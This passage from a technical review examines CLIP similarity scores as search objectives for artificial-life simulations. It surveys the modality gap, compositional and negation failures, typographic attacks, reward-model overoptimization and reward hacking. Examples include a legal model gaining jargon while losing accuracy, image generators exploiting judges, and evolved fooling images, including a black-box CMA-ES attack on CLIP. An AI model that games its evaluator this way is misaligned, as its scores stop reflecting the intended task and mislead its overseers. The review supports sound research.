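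Later, *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the differences in data and initialization and still found a gap at the end of training. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attribute the gap to an imbalance of information. A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder has no way to predict which parts the caption will pick out, so a true pair can never match perfectly. Training can also lower the loss by pushing wrong pairs apart, and because the loss compares images only with texts, this pushes the two groups away from each other. To test this explanation, they trained models on pictures of digits that varied in colour, size and thickness. The gap shrank as the captions mentioned more of these properties, and with complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap. With real web images, cutting the captions to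 a half or a quarter of their length made the gap larger.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, produced a gap without any text. They gave two image encoders identical starting weights and trained them to match two versions of the same handwritten digit. At low temperatures, including the 0.01 that CLIP reached in training, the two sets of embeddings separated immediately. Their explanation is that an encoder can lower the loss by moving its embeddings away from everything the other encoder produces. When they also included wrong pairs from within each set, moving away no longer helped and the gap shrank. The result doesn't rule out the information account, because each encoder received a differently rotated, cropped and noisy copy of the digit, which didn't determine exactly what the other received. By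 contrast, *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) offers a proof that neither the cones nor the temperature affects the gap that training converges to, and attributes the gap to embeddings that use too few of the available dimensions.

For a search with one prompt, an offset that is the same for every picture wouldn't change the ranking. The gap becomes a problem when optimization finds fooling images, whose embeddings can lie closer to the text than those of any natural picture. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reports that shifting the image and text embeddings closer together had inconsistent effects on performance. One reason, according to Schrodi and colleagues, is that the two groups are organized differently internally, so a concept's nearest neighbours among the images are not its nearest neighbours among the texts.

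### What reaches the encoder

Because the caterpillar search scored only the final frame, the CLIP score didn't account for the simulation's rules or motion. Two settings that produce the same final frame get the same score, even if the particles hold together as a body in one simulation and only drift past each other in the second. In a single frame, a flock in flight can also look identical to a frozen arrangement of dots. Averaging the embeddings of several frames, a common way of applying CLIP to video, doesn't recover the motion, because the average doesn't depend on the order of the frames.

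CLIP also gives some features of an image more weight than others. Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the 98 models they examined were biased towards objects over properties such as colour or texture, and traced this to what captions usually mention. In one experiment, they trained five models on the digit pictures and chose a different property for each model's captions to always name. Each model became biased towards that property. A caption for a photograph of a caterpillar will nearly always contain the word "caterpillar" but seldom the number of segments, so the score for "a caterpillar" probably rewards overall resemblance more than a correct body plan.

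Associations from captions can override what is visible. In *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, Boisnard (2026) had three encoders rank 301 artworks from dark to bright. The original CLIP placed Joseph Kosuth's neon works among the brightest, although the photographs show them against black and contain few bright pixels. Boisnard attributes this to captions that connect "neon" with light. An encoder with the same architecture but different training data put Ludwig Meidner's apocalyptic scenes among the darkest, while SigLIP picked Rembrandt, La Tour and Vermeer, whose paintings are visibly dark. Many simulations draw bright dots on a black background, so they could score well on a prompt about light or glow because of the rendering style alone.

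### Relations, counts and negation

A prompt often describes how things are arranged as well as what they are. Winoground, an early test of whether models use this information, has pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, and one image for each caption. ARO keeps the image fixed and checks whether a model scores the right caption higher than one with altered order, relations or attributes. What's Up tests spatial relations between two objects. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews this line of work and adds counting as a weakness.

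Newer encoders have improved less than their results on other tests suggest. Delisle and Perona (2026) argue in *CompoSET* that earlier tests were too easy because the two images usually differed in everything, not only in the detail being tested. They made 1,776 pairs of images that differ by a single edit, such as changing a red tin to blue. On average, the edit changes only 8 per cent of the pixels. An encoder passes if both correct pairings of image and caption score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would pass 16.7 per cent of the time, and all 22 encoders did worse. The best, a version of SigLIP-2, passed 13.9 per cent of the time, and an early CLIP passed 4.4 per cent. All the encoders whose results they list were also at or below chance on Winoground and What's Up.

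Scores fall below chance when an encoder prefers the same caption for both images, because it then fails every time, whereas random guessing sometimes succeeds. Delisle and Perona found this kind of bias on What's Up, where an early CLIP picked the right caption 92.2 per cent of the time when the answer was "on" and 22.3 per cent of the time when it was "under".

The 22 encoders passed between 17.2 and 52.4 per cent of the time when one object changed colour, but 21 of them passed at most 5.8 per cent of the time when two objects swapped colours. Most encoders can detect that red and green are present but not which object has which colour. In a search for "a red core inside a green ring", a green core inside a red ring may therefore score just as high.

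A search uses only half of this test, because it holds the prompt fixed and compares pictures, but that half is no easier. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), CLIP had to choose the right image for each of two captions, where guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. It succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time when the images differed in colour, 8.2 per cent for size and 7.8 per cent for quantity. Comparing parts of the image with parts of the caption raised the combined score for colour from 1.2 to over 50 per cent, but the score for quantity stayed below 4 per cent. Scoring images against a prompt for "three cells" therefore does little to guide a search towards exactly three.

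Extra training helps on some tests. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over CLIP of 21.9 per cent on ARO's word-order test and 14.4 per cent on its relations test. But ARO changes the caption and keeps the image, while a search keeps the prompt and changes the image. NegCLIP, an earlier model given extra training on altered captions, passed only 7.0 per cent of CompoSET. Delisle and Perona also found that most encoders scored two or three percentage points lower when the same edit appeared in a longer caption, which is a reason to keep prompts short.

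Similarity scores handle negation even less reliably. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) asked encoders to pick the right description of a picture from four. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct description said what was in the picture, and 3 per cent when it said what was absent. The models often chose a sentence that denied something plainly visible, apparently because it named the right object. Larger versions of CLIP did no better, and neither did SigLIP. One likely cause is that at most 0.7 per cent of training captions contain negation, a figure cited in *Not Just What's There* (2026). *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still finds that CLIP models ignore negation, though it also finds a direction in the embedding space that can be used to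 steer them without retraining. With plain CLIP, the prompt "a cell without a nucleus" is likely to give higher scores to cells that have one.

### Written words in the picture

CLIP was trained on web images, many of which contain writing, and it learned to read some of it. Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a written word can make CLIP misclassify the object it is attached to. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that this still happens, with a picture of a cat that CLIP labels a goose because the word "Goose" is written across it.

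*SCAM* (2025) measures the effect with photographs of objects beside handwritten words, along with clean and digital-text versions of the same scenes. Across 99 vision-language models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 per cent, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which applies such attacks to household robots. Liu and colleagues traced the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of the image encoder that gather information from different places in the picture. Turning those heads away from the image patches improved accuracy on the attacked images by up to 46.9 per cent and reduced it by at most 1 per cent on ordinary ones.

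The simplest precaution in a simulation is to keep step counters, labels and legends out of the frame. A substrate such as Lenia, with thousands of starting values the search can adjust, might also form a pattern that CLIP recognizes as a word.

### A test under optimization

All these tests used pictures that nobody had optimized. The clearest early test of a program maximizing the score is *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. The reward at each moment was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current frame and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". For each task, they used the first prompt they tried.

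A person then watched 100 recordings per task and counted each one as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

| Task | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

These human ratings have limits. For each task, one of the researchers rated only the saved controller with the highest CLIP score from four runs, so 100 per cent doesn't mean that every run worked. The robot's body and the physics engine also fixed almost everything in the frame except the pose, so the search had far less freedom than a search over pixels.

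The failures to cross its arms and to put its hands on its hips fit a weakness of the encoder. On the robot, both poses look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't tell the difference. Standing on one leg may have been physically impossible because the robot's feet are round.

The rendering mattered as much as the prompt. With the simulator's default look, the robot succeeded at kneeling 36 per cent of the time. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91 per cent, and a fixed camera angled slightly down at the robot raised it to 100 per cent. In a simpler task, where a car has to climb a hill, training failed with the plain line drawing and succeeded once the hill and the car had textures. Rocamonde and colleagues think that realistic frames work better because they are closer to CLIP's training images. Artificial-life substrates look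 nothing like photographs, so the choice of colours and background could decide whether a search succeeds.

The size of the encoder mattered too. They tried four versions of CLIP on the kneeling task, and only the largest, ViT-bigG-14, worked. It reached 100 per cent and the other three 0 per cent. Behind this jump was a gradual improvement. For each encoder they also measured how well the score separated frames that a person had labelled as kneeling from other frames, using a distance that for such tasks comes to

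*D* = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between the score and the labels. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no relation. It fell steadily as the encoders grew, with no sign of the point at which training would begin to work. A modest gain in agreement can therefore turn complete failure into complete success, at least for a pose as specific as kneeling.

### Goal-baseline regularization

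Most of what CLIP encodes about a frame is irrelevant to whether the robot is kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove the irrelevant part with a second prompt, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. When the goal was "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline was "a humanoid robot". They wanted the reward to rise as the frame's encoding moved from the baseline towards the goal.

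Let **g**, **b** and **s** be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the current frame, all scaled to length 1. Let *L* be the straight line through **b** and **g**, and let proj(**s**) be the point on *L* closest to **s**. The regularized score is

*R* = 1 − ½ |α proj(**s**) + (1 − α) **s** − **g**|²,

where α sets the strength, from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the projection drops out. Since |**s** − **g**|² = 2 − 2 **s** · **g** for vectors of length 1, *R* is then just the cosine **s** · **g**.

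The formula is easier to understand in another form. The step from **s** to its projection is at right angles to the line, so Pythagoras' theorem splits the squared distance in two:

*R* = 1 − ½ [ (1 − *t*)² |**g** − **b**|² + (1 − α)² *h*² ].

Here *h* is the distance from **s** to the line, and *t* is the progress along it, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal:

*t* = (**s** − **b**) · (**g** − **b**) / |**g** − **b**|².

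The first term penalizes a lack of progress, and the second penalizes anything else in the picture. The second term shrinks as α grows and disappears at full strength, α = 1.

Suppose the goal embedding is **g** = (1, 0, 0) and the baseline embedding is **b** = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Frame A has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), and frame B has the same embedding as the baseline, (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both have a cosine of 0.6 with the goal, so they get the same raw score.

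The direction from baseline to goal is **g** − **b** = (0.4, −0.8, 0), with squared length 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. For frame A, **s** − **b** = (0, −0.8, 0.8), and its dot product with that direction is 0.64. Its progress is 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8, so its full-strength score is 1 − ½ × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.984. Frame B has made no progress, so it scores 1 − ½ × 1 × 0.8 = 0.60. The regularized score is now higher for the frame that has moved away from the baseline.

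But frame A also has a component of 0.8 in the third direction, which is unrelated to either prompt and larger than its component along the goal. The projection leaves this component out. Frame C is the extreme case, since its embedding, (0, 0, 1), lies entirely in the third direction and has a cosine of 0 with both prompts.

| Frame | Raw score (α = 0) | Half strength (α = 0.5) | Full strength (α = 1) |
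| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| B: (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C: (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

At full strength, a picture of nothing relevant scores higher than a picture of an ordinary robot. The numerator of *t* expands to **s** · **g** − **s** · **b** + 1 − **g** · **b**, where only the difference between the two cosines, **s** · **g** − **s** · **b**, depends on the picture. A search can therefore raise the score by matching the goal better or by matching the baseline worse, and a frame in which the robot is no longer recognizable matches the baseline worse.

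Using a difference also has the advantage of cancelling whatever the modality gap adds equally to both cosines. If the two prompts had a cosine of 0.9 with each other, a frame that scored 0.30 with the goal and 0.28 with the baseline would have a progress of (0.02 + 0.1) / 0.2 = 0.6, although both raw scores are low.

The method helped with some tasks but not others. On the textured hill, it gave the car a reward that rose smoothly towards the top. For kneeling, it brought the score closer to the human labels, especially with the smaller encoders. But the 100 per cent results came without it, and it didn't fix the three poses that had failed. Strengths of 0.4 and 0.6 made those results worse. If CLIP barely distinguishes crossed arms from standing, the line between the two prompts carries little useful information.

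### Similarity rewards in 2026

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, found many of the same problems with simulated robot arms. They scored the frames of a successful attempt to press a button and found that CLIP's reward fluctuated and often fell as the arm approached its goal. When they embedded frames from five tasks, each filmed from three viewpoints, the embeddings grouped by camera position instead of by task. This is a reason to fix the camera, zoom and colours before an evolutionary search. Otherwise the search may improve its score by changing the view, with little change to the simulation.

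The MARVL system makes three changes. It retrains the image encoder on 500 pictures from several viewpoints so that it separates the scene from the camera angle. It extends the goal-baseline idea by splitting a task into stages and favouring the direction from each stage's starting image to its goal image. It also estimates how high irrelevant frames score early in training and suppresses rewards below that level. On eight tasks, MARVL learned faster and succeeded more often than earlier vision-language reward methods, and on some it matched or beat a hand-designed reward. The robots still learned the tasks without the directional step and the stages but took longer, and performance dropped without the retraining.

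Some of these methods would not help an evolution strategy such as CMA-ES, which uses only the order of the candidates. Suppressing low scores with a smooth curve would change nothing when each candidate has a single frame, whereas retraining the encoder or measuring progress in a chosen direction would change the order.

Zhou and colleagues also rewarded the robot for completing the task, which the simulator could check. The similarity score guided exploration, but it didn't have to define success by itself. A search for "a caterpillar" has no such check, so the similarity score is its entire objective.

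## How optimization produces high scores that miss the intent

A search that keeps the highest-scoring pictures will keep some because they match the prompt and others because the judge overrates them. The proportion of overrated pictures depends on how many pictures the search tries and how large the judge's errors can get.

### Selection with ordinary errors

Suppose a picture's score is its quality plus an error, where the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the highest-scoring of 16 pictures has an expected score of 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5. Quality and error have the same variance, so each accounts for half of that on average, about 1.25.

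The caterpillar search scored 160,000 pictures. The highest of 160,000 standard normal draws averages about 4.5, which gives a winning score of about 6.4, with quality and error at about 3.2 each. The judge overrates this winner by much more than it overrates the winner of 16, but the picture is also much better. Scoring 10,000 times as many pictures multiplied the expected quality by only about 2.5.

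Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this case. If both averages are 0, the expected quality of a picture is its score times

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

With an error variance of 4, that factor is one fifth, and the highest-scoring of 160,000 pictures has an expected quality of about 2.0. A noisier judge slows the search, but as long as quality and error are normal and independent, more selection never lowers the expected quality.

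The figures assume independent draws. An evolution strategy samples each batch around the highest-scoring samples from earlier batches, so it can reach scores that independent sampling would practically never find, and larger errors too.

### Why quality stalls or falls

In the next case, one picture in 1,000 gets an extra 10 points unrelated to its quality. The table shows the winner's expected quality with and without these bonuses.

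| Pictures scored | Normal error only | With rare bonuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 |
| 160,000 | 3.18 | 1.89 |

If about one picture in 1,000 gets an undeserved bonus large enough to beat every picture without one, a search of 16 pictures will usually contain no overrated pictures. A search of 1,000 contains one on average, and it wins whatever its quality. A search of 160,000 contains about 160, and picking the best of them partly restores quality, provided that overrated pictures are as good as the rest on average. If the bonus instead goes to fooling images, which people don't recognize as matches, a longer search only finds a higher-scoring fooling image.

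Errors with a heavy tail, where the chance of a large error shrinks slowly with its size, are worse in the long run. Suppose the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. The largest of 160,000 errors will then typically be in the hundreds, while the highest quality is only about 4.5. The winner's score is almost entirely error, and its expected quality is less than 0.01. CLIP's errors can't grow without limit, because its score is a cosine and cannot exceed 1. But good matches score only about 0.3, which leaves a lot of room for errors to produce higher scores.

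In these examples the errors follow the same distribution throughout the search. A real judge may be accurate on pictures like its training data and make much larger errors elsewhere, which is the extremal case of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues give the example of a judge trained only on data in which longer answers were better. It learns to reward length, and selection then favours answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator also gives the same score to many different outputs. If a faithful result and a superficial one score equally, the search will tend to end with whichever is easier to reach.

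According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a judge's errors do harm only if they favour the outputs that optimization produces. The paper cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that true quality can rise steadily during optimization, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### Measured curves

The best measurements of this effect come from language models. Developers train chatbots to score highly on a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues studied how the true quality of the answers changes as this score rises. Asking people at every point would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized answers for the smaller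 models' scores, and checked those answers with the large model.

They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other was to sample *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score, with *n* up to 60,000. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers' distribution has moved from the original one. For the best of *n* it is

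KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

which is about 1.8 for 16 draws and 11 for 160,000. Its square root, *d*, is then about 1.35 and 3.3. In the example with ordinary errors, quality was 1.25 and 3.2 at these two points, so it grew almost in proportion to *d*. The measured curves bend downwards instead. Gao and colleagues found that

true reward = *d* (α − β *d*) for the best of *n*, and

true reward = *d* (α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

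Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly it fades. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 draws. The best of 160,000 draws would have a higher score but a slightly lower true reward, about 1.1.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Since independent normal errors cannot make quality fall, they attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which suggests they stayed accurate further from the starting model. In the reinforcement learning runs, a penalty for moving away from the starting model worked no better than stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend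 on their settings. The experiment uses the large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality, so it misses any mistake that people would notice but that doesn't lower those scores.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The score can therefore depart from the intent even when there is no separate judge for the optimizer to exploit. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

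In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the peak in true reward depends on the amount of data used to train the judge. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward among selections from up to 8,192 answers. This peak improved slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40 per cent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

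Their theory explains why a search can stall even if its errors never become extreme. Let *M* be the number of comparisons, *K* the allowed KL divergence, σ the spread of true quality, and *p* the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. In their model, the expected gain is at most

σ √(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The first limit comes from the amount of optimization and the second from the data. The data contain no information about an answer that appears in no comparison, so its expected quality is only average. No method can therefore be expected to do better than choosing the best answer that does appear. Once *K* passes roughly ln(*pM*), more optimization brings no benefit and may do harm. The model is stylized, because it treats the qualities of different answers as independent, whereas a real judge can generalize from one to another. CLIP also learned from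 captions, not comparisons, so researchers can't use the formula to decide when to stop a search. But the reasoning still applies, because more iterations don't give the encoder any more information about caterpillars.

Performance on the intended task can fall very early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 within the first 45 of 476 training steps, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The KL divergence was then below 0.01, far less than picking the better of two samples would produce. Gao and colleagues had already warned against using KL to compare different methods of optimization, because a small change aimed at the right weakness can have a large effect. By the end of training, the model's answers had more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average. On a larger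 set of 320 examples, it got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

### Image generators trained on a judge's score

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in image generation in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates images from text, to maximize several automatic scores. One came from HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which images people prefer. Another came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the objects in the prompt are present. A third came from a generative judge that assesses whether the image matches the prompt.

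Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, and the scores collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the generative judge produced plain scenes with the object in the middle. The models improved on the score they were trained on and on closely related ones, but other scores often fell. Training on HPS, for example, raised the pictures' aesthetic score but made them match the requested objects less well.

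Under every reward, the images also contained structural mistakes, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, one with such artifacts and one without. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53 per cent of pairs, barely above chance, and an aesthetic score did so in only 42 per cent. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and the generative judge in 149, so in most pairs neither penalized the artifact.

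Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier and moderately improved both kinds of score, but the pictures still had oversaturated colours and artifacts. This would be expected if neither judge penalizes those flaws. A search can no longer gain by sacrificing the requested object for colour, because the detector's score would fall, but a sixth finger lowers neither score. Hong and colleagues had more success when they added a reward trained specifically to detect artifacts.

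Their measurements of realism are less clear-cut than their examples suggest. They had GPT-4o rate the realism of the finished models' pictures. For the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, the rating rose under every reward, from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.55 to 0.47 with HPS and to 0.52 with the detector, but rose to 0.58 with the generative judge and to 0.57 with HPS and the detector together. The smaller model may have started with more room for improvement. Gao and colleagues similarly found that larger language models gained less from optimization against the same reward model. GPT-4o could also have overlooked some of the artifacts.

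For simulations, HPS is the most relevant of these rewards because it is built on CLIP. If a search controls the colours as well as the dynamics, it may easily raise the score by making the pictures bright and saturated, which is another reason to fix the colours in advance.

### Pictures evolved against a classifier

Hong and colleagues' generator had learned from real images, which limits how strange its pictures can become. Evolution can instead start from random numbers. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best image so far for each category. At each step it picks one of these images at random, mutates it, and replaces the best image in any category where the mutated one scores higher.

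The experiments used two image encodings. The direct encoding stores three numbers for each pixel. The indirect encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Changing one weight in a CPPN affects the whole image, and CPPN images tend to be symmetrical or repetitive.

With the direct encoding, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence that the static showed the target object was only 22 per cent, but in 45 categories it was at least 99 per cent. Averaging the score over ten crops of each image did not prevent this. The crops were nearly as large as the image, so they overlapped heavily, and smaller ones might have worked better.

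Images evolved with CPPNs fooled the classifier far more often. After 5,000 generations its median confidence in them was 88 per cent, about the same as for real photographs, and many scored above 99.99 per cent although people could not tell what they were meant to be. Limiting a search to smooth, regular pictures therefore does not by itself prevent fooling, and here it seems to have helped evolution find the features the classifier responds to.

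The same kind of search can also produce recognizable pictures. Nguyen and colleagues turned it into an "innovation engine" that uses a classifier's confidence to generate a wide variety of images automatically. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (Cully and Demiris, 2018) reports that it produced images looking like strawberries, televisions and doughnuts. Even the original experiment on fooling images produced convincing images of a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard and a monarch butterfly. Nguyen and colleagues entered some of the images in a selective art competition at a university museum, which accepted and displayed them.

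The difference is better explained by how much of an object's appearance a picture needs to score highly than by the encoding. CPPNs produced both kinds of picture, and visitors to Picbreeder had also used them to evolve recognizable ones. According to Nguyen and colleagues, evolution only has to produce features that distinguish one category from the others. Red stitching on white was enough for a baseball, and orange on blue for a starfish. Repeating a feature often raised the confidence a little more, so a picture might show far more buttons than any real remote control. A chain-link fence is little more than a repeated pattern, so the features that distinguish it from other categories are also most of what a person would look for.

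If this explanation is right, the risk depends on the prompt. A chain of round segments on an empty background is much of what makes a caterpillar recognizable, so a simulation that scores well has a fair chance of looking like a caterpillar to a person. For a prompt such as "a diverse ecosystem of cells", a simulation might get a high score for its colour and texture alone.

Whether an image seems to match its label also depends on whether the viewer already knows the label, as a researcher who wrote the prompt does. Nguyen and colleagues write that people often would not name the category on their own but could see why the classifier chose it once they knew the label.

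"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" explains its fooling images, which people can't recognize but classifiers label with high confidence, by what a classifier learns. A classifier estimates the probability of each category given an image by dividing the space of possible images into regions. Real photographs of starfish occupy a small part of the starfish region, and an image far from all of them can still lie deep inside it. A model that also estimated how probable the image itself was could discount such images. CLIP's similarity score doesn't include that estimate either, because CLIP was trained only to tell matching image-text pairs from mismatched ones.

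Many fooling images also work on a second classifier. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, both gave the same top label to about 64 per cent of the images evolved against one of them, but both gave that label with at least 99 per cent confidence for only 6 per cent of the images. Between two different architectures, the share with the same top label fell to about 19 per cent. When the score was the average confidence of three networks, evolution still found images that scored above 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

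Nguyen and colleagues also retrained classifiers with fooling images as an extra category. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. For the photograph classifier, one round reduced the median confidence from 88 to 12 per cent. But the retrained network had partly learned to recognize the style of CPPN images. It put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder in the category for fooling images. A judge retrained on failed simulations could likewise reject good ones because they also look like simulations.

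### One picture that matches many prompts

Freiberger and colleagues showed that an evolution strategy can fool CLIP using only its scores. They sought a single image, which they called a CLIPMasterPrint, that would score highly with many captions at once. They maximized the image's lowest similarity score across the target captions, so a very good match with a few captions could not make up for a poor match with the rest.

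An image has too many pixels for CMA-ES to search directly, so CMA-ES searched the compressed codes of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose decoder turns each code into a full picture. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, a code has 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136 numbers. CMA-ES proposed about 28 codes per iteration for 50,000 iterations, or about 1.4 million evaluations. For each code, CLIP scored the decoded picture, and CMA-ES received the lowest score.

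For the 25 categories used in the search, the resulting image scored higher than 97.92 per cent of real photographs did with their own category names. For the other 975 categories, which played no part in the search, it outscored an average of 74.02 per cent of the photographs. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to related categories. To test the idea, they used gradients to make images that targeted half of the subtypes of "dog", "vegetable" and two other words, and these images scored almost as well on the remaining subtypes. Rewording a prompt is therefore a weak test of whether a picture matches it, since a fooling image is likely to score well with the new wording too.

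Gradient ascent produced even higher scores than black-box search. With the ten famous paintings as targets, the evolved image scored between 0.32 and 0.38, at least as high as each painting scored with its own title. The image found by gradient ascent scored about 0.55, which is further above a genuine match than a genuine match is above noise.

A researcher might notice a score of 0.55, because no natural image comes close. But the evolved image for the 25 categories scored only about 0.30, as a good photograph would, so a researcher could not tell from the score alone that anything was wrong.

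Freiberger and colleagues trace the weakness to the modality gap, which lets unnatural images lie close to many texts at once. The best support comes from an ordinary picture that they altered slightly until it matched all the captions. It still resembled the original to a person, but the cosine between the two images' embeddings was only 0.29. When they allowed only smaller changes to the pixels, the method worked poorly. Images made in the same way also fooled two newer models, BLIP and SigLIP.

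### Could the Lenia search do the same?

The search for the fooling image and the search in Lenia by Kumar and colleagues look similar on paper.

| | Fooling image for 25 categories | Lenia search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 3,136 | 3,117 |
| Evaluations | about 1.4 million | 160,000 |
| Evaluations per parameter | about 446 | about 51 |
| From parameters to picture | trained image decoder | 256 simulation steps |
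| Target | 25 captions at once | one prompt |

The almost equal number of parameters doesn't mean that Lenia can render such images, because counting the numbers the search can change doesn't show which pictures they produce. Stable Diffusion's decoder is built to turn codes into pictures of almost anything, and even a code slightly outside the usual range gives a detailed picture. In Lenia, nearly all the parameters describe the starting pattern. The simulation then applies the same local rule everywhere 256 times, which can erase most of the detail, so very different starts may end as the same creature or as an empty screen.

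Freiberger and colleagues found that the information in their fooling images was spread over the whole picture, and that covering or cropping part of an image weakened the effect. A small creature on an empty background has less room for a pattern that spread out.

The Lenia search has an easier target, however, because it needs a high score for only one prompt, so a picture would have to fool CLIP about one caption rather than 25. The attack shows that CLIP scores are enough to guide a black-box search to a fooling image if the renderer can produce one. A researcher could test whether Lenia can by running the Lenia search with Freiberger and colleagues' objective. If one Lenia picture reached 0.3 with 25 unrelated captions, that would show that Lenia can produce fooling images. Scores that stayed near those of random noise would suggest that it can't, at least within the search budget.

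### A simulated arm that scribbles

Cully and Demiris observed a similar failure in an evolved simulation, though their judge was an autoencoder rather than a vision-language model. They evolved movements for a simulated robot arm with eight joints so that its hand would draw digits. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. They had trained theirs on handwritten digits, so it should reconstruct digits well and other shapes badly. Drawings with a smaller reconstruction error received a better score.

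One version of the search set the joint angles directly, using 40 to 120 parameters per drawing. The other built each drawing from lines and arcs that the arm had learned to draw earlier. Over ten repetitions of the experiment, the direct version got better scores, both on average and for its best drawings, but its drawings looked like scribbles apart from the 0s and 1s. The version that used lines and arcs drew recognizable digits despite its lower scores.

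Cully and Demiris conclude that the direct search had more freedom to produce the exact features the network responds to. They suspect the arcs helped by ruling out the abrupt angles that made up the scribbles. They did not test this separately and judged the drawings themselves, without independent raters.

The search fooled the autoencoder even though an autoencoder responds to whether a picture resembles its training data, which is roughly the property Nguyen and colleagues hoped would make a model harder to fool. This is not a full test of their proposal, because an autoencoder doesn't estimate the probability of an image. The experiment also shows that restricting a search can help, whereas the regular patterns of CPPNs had made fooling easier. The arcs matched the way people write digits, so they excluded many bad drawings and few good ones. The rules of Particle Life or Lenia also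 restrict the picture, but nobody designed them to resemble caterpillars, and how well they protect against fooling may vary from prompt to prompt.

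## Prompt sequences, generated prompts and gradual drift

A search can miss the intent even when it produces no fooling images. Someone who wants to simulate a process, such as cell division, may get images that each match their prompt but come from a different process. If the prompt changes during the search, the results can match the current prompt in every round and still drift away from the original request.

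### From one cell to two cells

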